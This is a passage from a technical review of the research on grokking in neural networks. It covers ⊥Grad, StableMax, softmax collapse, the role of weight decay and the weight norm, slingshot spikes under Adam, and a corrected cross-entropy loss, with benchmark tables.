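If gradients align with the weights only after a network has fitted its data, ⊥Grad should do little when the data is hard to fit. Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, measured this alignment on MNIST digits with some deliberately wrong labels. With 500 training examples, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the weights was noticeably negative, so gradient descent increased the norm of the weights. With 48,000 examples, the similarity was close to zero, and ⊥Grad's projection removed almost nothing from the gradient.

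⊥Grad improved test accuracy on the small training sets. With 500 examples and 30% of the labels wrong, it raised a small convolutional network's test accuracy from 52.2% to 69.0% and a perceptron's from 64.0% to 67.7%. It also cut the convolutional network's training accuracy from 96.8% to 71.2%, about the same as the 70% of labels that were correct. The benefit there came from fitting fewer wrong labels, not from generalizing sooner after a perfect fit. On CIFAR-10, Mai found no consistent advantage, and networks trained with ⊥Grad eventually memorized the wrong labels too.

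Prieto and colleagues tested both of their methods on standard benchmarks. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes), and they trained GPT-2 Small, a language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives test accuracy in percent. For WikiText-103, a prediction counts as correct if the right next token (a word or part of one) is among the model's five most likely predictions.

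| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, usual optimizer | 87.17 ± 0.2 | 59.98 ± 0.4 | 69.33 ± 0.04 | 60.48 ± 0.04 |
| StableMax | 87.01 ± 0.2 | 60.63 ± 0.4 | 65.87 ± 0.22 | 51.85 ± 0.47 |
| ⊥Grad | 87.22 ± 0.2 | 62.69 ± 0.1 | 68.95 ± 0.03 | 59.64 ± 0.04 |

⊥Grad clearly helps only on CIFAR-100 and does slightly worse on the two largest datasets. The WikiText-103 result is unsurprising, because GPT-2 went through the text once and had little opportunity to memorize it. StableMax scores 3.5 points lower than softmax on ImageNet and 8.6 lower on WikiText-103. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the developers of two reasoning models, HRM and TRM, still trained them with StableMax for stability. The same paper introduces versions of StableMax that follow the exponential more closely, to regain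 some of softmax's accuracy.

Hedges's results on CIFAR-10 show that reducing logits does not necessarily improve accuracy. With a tenth of the training images and 20 seeds, ⊥Grad lowered the average largest logit from 13.58 to 13.03, and accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 75.2% for ordinary training. In a wider network, the largest logit fell much further, from 12.1 to 8.7, again with no significant change in accuracy. The test loss did improve, because the networks were less confident when they were wrong.

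## Why the weights grow, and whether their growth matters

In the best-known early explanations of grokking, a network memorizes with large weights and generalizes once weight decay has shrunk them. Prieto and colleagues give the weight norm a smaller role. They argue that weights grow because larger weights are the usual way to scale up the logits, and that weight decay helps because it opposes this scaling. Liu, Cao and colleagues argue that the fastest growth comes after softmax collapse and results from rounding.

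### Generalization as the weights shrink

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) fixed the weight norm at a series of values and minimized the training loss at each one. The training loss falls as the norm rises, then stays near zero. The test loss is lowest in a middle range, which they call the Goldilocks zone, and rises on both sides of it. A network above the zone can therefore fit its training data without generalizing. The training loss then provides almost no gradient, so weight decay has to bring the norm down.

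If weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction γ per step, their norm takes about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps to fall from w₀ to the zone's norm w_c. Halving the norm takes about 690 steps when γ is 0.001 and 6,900 when it is 0.0001. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested this by doubling the initial weights of a small network and training it to imitate another. The time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. On algorithmic data, they almost eliminated grokking by holding the norm at a low value.

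Two later papers supplied proofs. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) studies gradient flow as weight decay approaches zero. The weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions that fit the data. They then move slowly along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a similar result for squared error and illustrates it with a tiny network.

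The network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example. If the weights start at (−1, 1), gradient descent raises both equally until they are near (0, 2). These weights fit the example but would give 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to the point closest to the origin, (1, 1), where the network adds any two numbers correctly. Close to the line, the loss gradient is perpendicular to it, so the loss keeps the weights on the line and only weight decay moves them along it.

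Neither proof shows that smaller weights generalize better. They do in this example, but Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that the general claim is a separate assumption.

Musat also simulated the first layer of a network on addition modulo 37, always setting the second layer to fit the training data exactly. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, although the training loss was zero throughout. Scaling the outputs would have raised this squared-error loss, so naive loss minimization cannot have caused the delay.

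Cross-entropy, which Prieto and colleagues use, fits this picture only approximately. In exact arithmetic, no finite weights bring the loss to zero, so the weights have no set of zero-loss solutions to drift along. Boursier and colleagues exclude classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because that set then lies "at infinity". Musat also lists cross-entropy as a limitation.

### How weight decay opposes scaling

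Weight decay moves the weights exactly opposite to their own direction. In a homogeneous network that has memorized its data, this is the reverse of the NLM direction, so Prieto and colleagues are not surprised that weight decay is the most reliable way to induce grokking.

To explain why generalization still comes late, Prieto and colleagues treat weight decay as a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, which is equivalent under stochastic gradient descent. They tracked the penalty and the cross-entropy loss separately during training. At first the cross-entropy fell while the penalty rose, because scaling the logits reduced the cross-entropy by more than it increased the penalty. Eventually further scaling no longer reduced the total loss. From then on, only changes in the direction of the weights could reduce it, and the cross-entropy and the penalty fell together.

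In the earlier three-layer example, the loss pushes outward along the weights with a strength of 1.28 when the logits are (2, 0, 0). At (10, 0, 0), the push is about 0.0027, roughly 470 times weaker, while the norm has grown by a factor of 1.7 and the penalty's inward pull by a factor of 2.9. A stronger penalty balances the loss's push sooner, which fits the shorter delays that Prieto and colleagues found with stronger weight decay.

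*Omnigrok* also predicts shorter delays with stronger weight decay, so that result does not favor either explanation. Results with L1 regularization, which pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, are more informative. Prieto and colleagues argue that L1 can be too weak to stop scaling in deep networks and transformers, because scaling enlarges large weights the most. Nanda and colleagues had consistently found no grokking in transformers with L1.

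A falling norm can also help by ending collapse. Prieto and colleagues trained a perceptron on a small set of MNIST digits after multiplying its initial weights by 100. Almost all the training examples went into collapse, and without weight decay the network stopped improving. With weight decay, the norm fell, some examples came out of collapse, and test accuracy rose.

### Generalization while the norm rises

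Prieto and colleagues' main evidence against the weight-norm explanations comes from their StableMax runs, in which the perceptrons generalized while their weight norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore does not require a falling weight norm.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report the same pattern in transformers. They trained one network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalized, then trained a second on arithmetic modulo 107 to match both the first network's output probabilities and the correct answers. The second network generalized from 20% of the pairs without weight decay, and its norm rose throughout. This is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the second network learned from one that had already generalized. Networks trained without a first network to learn from, and without weight decay, did not generalize within 15,000 steps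 even with 30% of the pairs. Singh and colleagues used StableMax, so avoiding softmax collapse may not always be enough for a network to generalize.

A rising norm also has a different effect under StableMax. Prieto and colleagues prove that StableMax gives the same probabilities as softmax applied to compressed logits, in which a positive logit x becomes ln(x + 1). A logit of 3,000 becomes about 8. The weights can therefore grow much larger before the network's predictions become extremely confident, so these runs do not show that a high norm is harmless under ordinary softmax.

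In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the weight norm under ordinary softmax. When the norm was free to change, perceptrons trained on addition modulo 59 generalized at a norm of about 55, whether they had 30% or 65% of the pairs for training. They also generalized when the researchers held the norm at other values after memorization, so generalization did not require that norm.

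| Norm, relative to the free-training value | Median steps to generalization |
|---|---|
| 15% below | 1,492 |
| Equal | 4,077 |
| 15% above | 13,426 |
| 30% above | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, each additional 10% roughly doubled the time. Anyone who stopped the last group at 20,000 steps would have concluded that a high norm prevents generalization. The norm had this effect only if it stayed high. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely changed the time by no more than about 15%. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, much less than the 19-fold range in the table.

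The effect depends on the architecture. In a one-layer transformer without layer normalization, moving the norm from 15% below its usual value to 15% above raised the time from 718 steps to about 74,000. With layer normalization, holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most doubled the delay. Truong found that dividing the logits by a temperature removed most of the delay from a raised norm. Both results support the view that the norm matters mainly where it sets the size of the logits.

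### Growth after collapse

The margin theorems predict that without regularization the weight norm grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In practice it sometimes grows almost exponentially, until the training loss jumps from near zero to the level of random guessing and then falls again. Thilak and colleagues described this cycle in 2022 and named it the slingshot mechanism. Prieto and colleagues suspected a link with softmax collapse but left the question open.

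Liu, Cao and colleagues trace the rapid growth to a feedback loop between the output weights and the features, the signals that enter the last layer. Each class has its own row of output weights, and its logit is the dot product of that row and the features.

1. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits are −0.00000003, 0.000000015 and 0.000000015, which sum to zero. The gradient on each row is its logit's gradient times the features, so the row gradients also cancel. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged.
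2. In collapse, the correct class's gradient rounds to zero while the other two remain. The wrong classes' rows still move away from the features, and the correct row no longer makes up for it. Over many examples, the average row drifts in the direction opposite to the average features.
3. The gradient on the features now has a part along the average row. Gradient descent moves the features away from that row, so the average features grow.
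4. Larger average features push the average row further in step 2, and the loop continues.

Liu, Cao and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation. They prove that the average row and the average features both grow exponentially if the features of each class have gathered around a single point and the small probability left on the wrong classes changes slowly. This growth differs from naive loss minimization because the two averages together add the same negative number to every logit, which changes neither the probabilities nor the margin.

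Adam makes the loop fast enough to matter. It divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size, so when gradients are tiny, its effective learning rate can rise from 0.001 to nearly 100,000. When Liu, Cao and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 after the loss had reached zero, the spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam.

The spike begins when the growth spreads out the features within a class and some examples fall back below the collapse threshold. Their correct-class gradients suddenly return, but Adam's running averages still reflect the earlier, tiny gradients, so the next update is about 50 times as large as the previous one and ruins the network's predictions.

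Two interventions support this explanation. Computing only the loss in float64, with the weights still in float32, eliminated the spikes. Subtracting the average logit gradient from every class's gradient, which restores the zero sum, also eliminated them. ResNet18 was the only tested network without spikes, because the probability it assigned to the wrong classes shrank too quickly for the loop to build up.

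The loop can also speed up growth without causing a spike. When Liu, Cao and colleagues trained VGG11, an image classifier, on small batches, about half the examples were in collapse after a million steps. The other half kept Adam's averages from shrinking too far, so no spike occurred, but the logits still grew rapidly. Removing either the average row or the average features slowed the late growth substantially.

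Liu, Cao and colleagues found the opposite in a language model with 110 million parameters trained on web text, where higher precision increased the growth. At each step, about 4,000 of 130,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with the loss computed in float32 and 498 in float64, so rounding clearly isn't the only source of rapid growth. The researchers suggest that common words already give the output rows a large average, which grows together with the features in the same direction. Collapse pushes the average row and the features in opposite directions and so slows their growth. Removing the average row stabilized the logits, which fits this explanation.

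These findings extend the order of events that Prieto and colleagues proposed. Collapse requires a large margin, so it cannot explain the growth that first produces one. Scaling the logits raises the margin to the threshold for collapse, and the unbalanced gradients can then speed up weight growth. Comparing this growth with the logarithmic rate also overstates the role of rounding, because the theorems behind that rate assume plain gradient descent, and Adam can enlarge the weights much faster even when the arithmetic is accurate.

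### Growth with a corrected loss

The corrected cross-entropy of Barron and colleagues shows how far the logits grow when rounding does not interfere. With weight decay, they stop growing once the two parts of AdamW's update cancel for every weight:

g/(|g| + ε) = −λθ

Here g is the gradient on the weight θ, λ is the decay parameter and ε is Adam's small constant. After memorization, g shrinks in proportion to e^(−m), where m is the logit margin. The left side stays close to 1 or −1 as long as g is much larger than ε. It shrinks enough for weight decay to balance it only when g falls below ε, so the margin settles near ln(1/ε).

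At the default ε of 10^−8, the predicted margin is 18.4, above the float32 collapse threshold of 16.6, so standard cross-entropy collapses before the margin can settle. With ε at 10^−7, the predicted margin is 16.1, and training settled without spikes. At the default ε, Barron and colleagues saw repeated spikes even with a weight decay parameter of 1. These results qualify the claim by Liu, Cao and colleagues that weight decay prevents slingshots by keeping margins below the threshold.

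They compared four losses in float32 on addition modulo 31, with weight decay and three values of ε. Each cell gives the average test accuracy, then the final margin.

| Loss | ε = 10^−8 | ε = 10^−12 | ε = 10^−16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-entropy | 100.0%; 17.9 | 99.6%; 27.4 | 99.0%; 36.8 |
| Standard cross-entropy | 94.3%; 13.0 | 96.4%; 15.1 | 96.5%; 12.7 |
| Standard, with zero-sum gradients | 97.9%; 17.0 | 48.9%; 18.9 | 49.3%; 18.9 |
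| StableMax | 97.3%; 3,200 | 95.6%; 5,661 | 97.3%; 6,313 |

The corrected loss reached the predicted margins almost exactly. Doubling the margin barely affected its final accuracy, so a large margin is compatible with generalization. These figures don't measure how long generalization took. StableMax was 1.7 to 4 points less accurate, but each setting had only three to five runs, and the results varied considerably between runs. Its margins were very large partly because it compresses its logits.

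The zero-sum correction removes the spikes but does not repair learning. It returns only 1/31 of the missing gradient to the correct class, and at the two smaller values of ε the network got about half the test pairs wrong.

Spikes can coincide with progress. In the modular division runs of Liu, Cao and colleagues, test accuracy rose in jumps, one at each spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Barron and colleagues attribute such benefits to layer normalization before the output layer. With this normalization, a spike enlarges the earlier weights without enlarging the logits, and later updates change the direction of those weights less, much as a lower learning rate would.

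Without layer normalization or weight decay, a spike cut test accuracy on a³ + b modulo 97 from 60% to 21%, a drop similar to the one on a² + b².

With the corrected loss, the network had reached 85% on a² + b² without weight decay, despite its growing logits. With a weight decay of 0.2, it reached 100%. Those runs also used a larger ε, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that weight decay does more than protect the network from rounding errors. Weight decay could help by limiting the logits, as Prieto and colleagues argue, or by favouring solutions with smaller weights.
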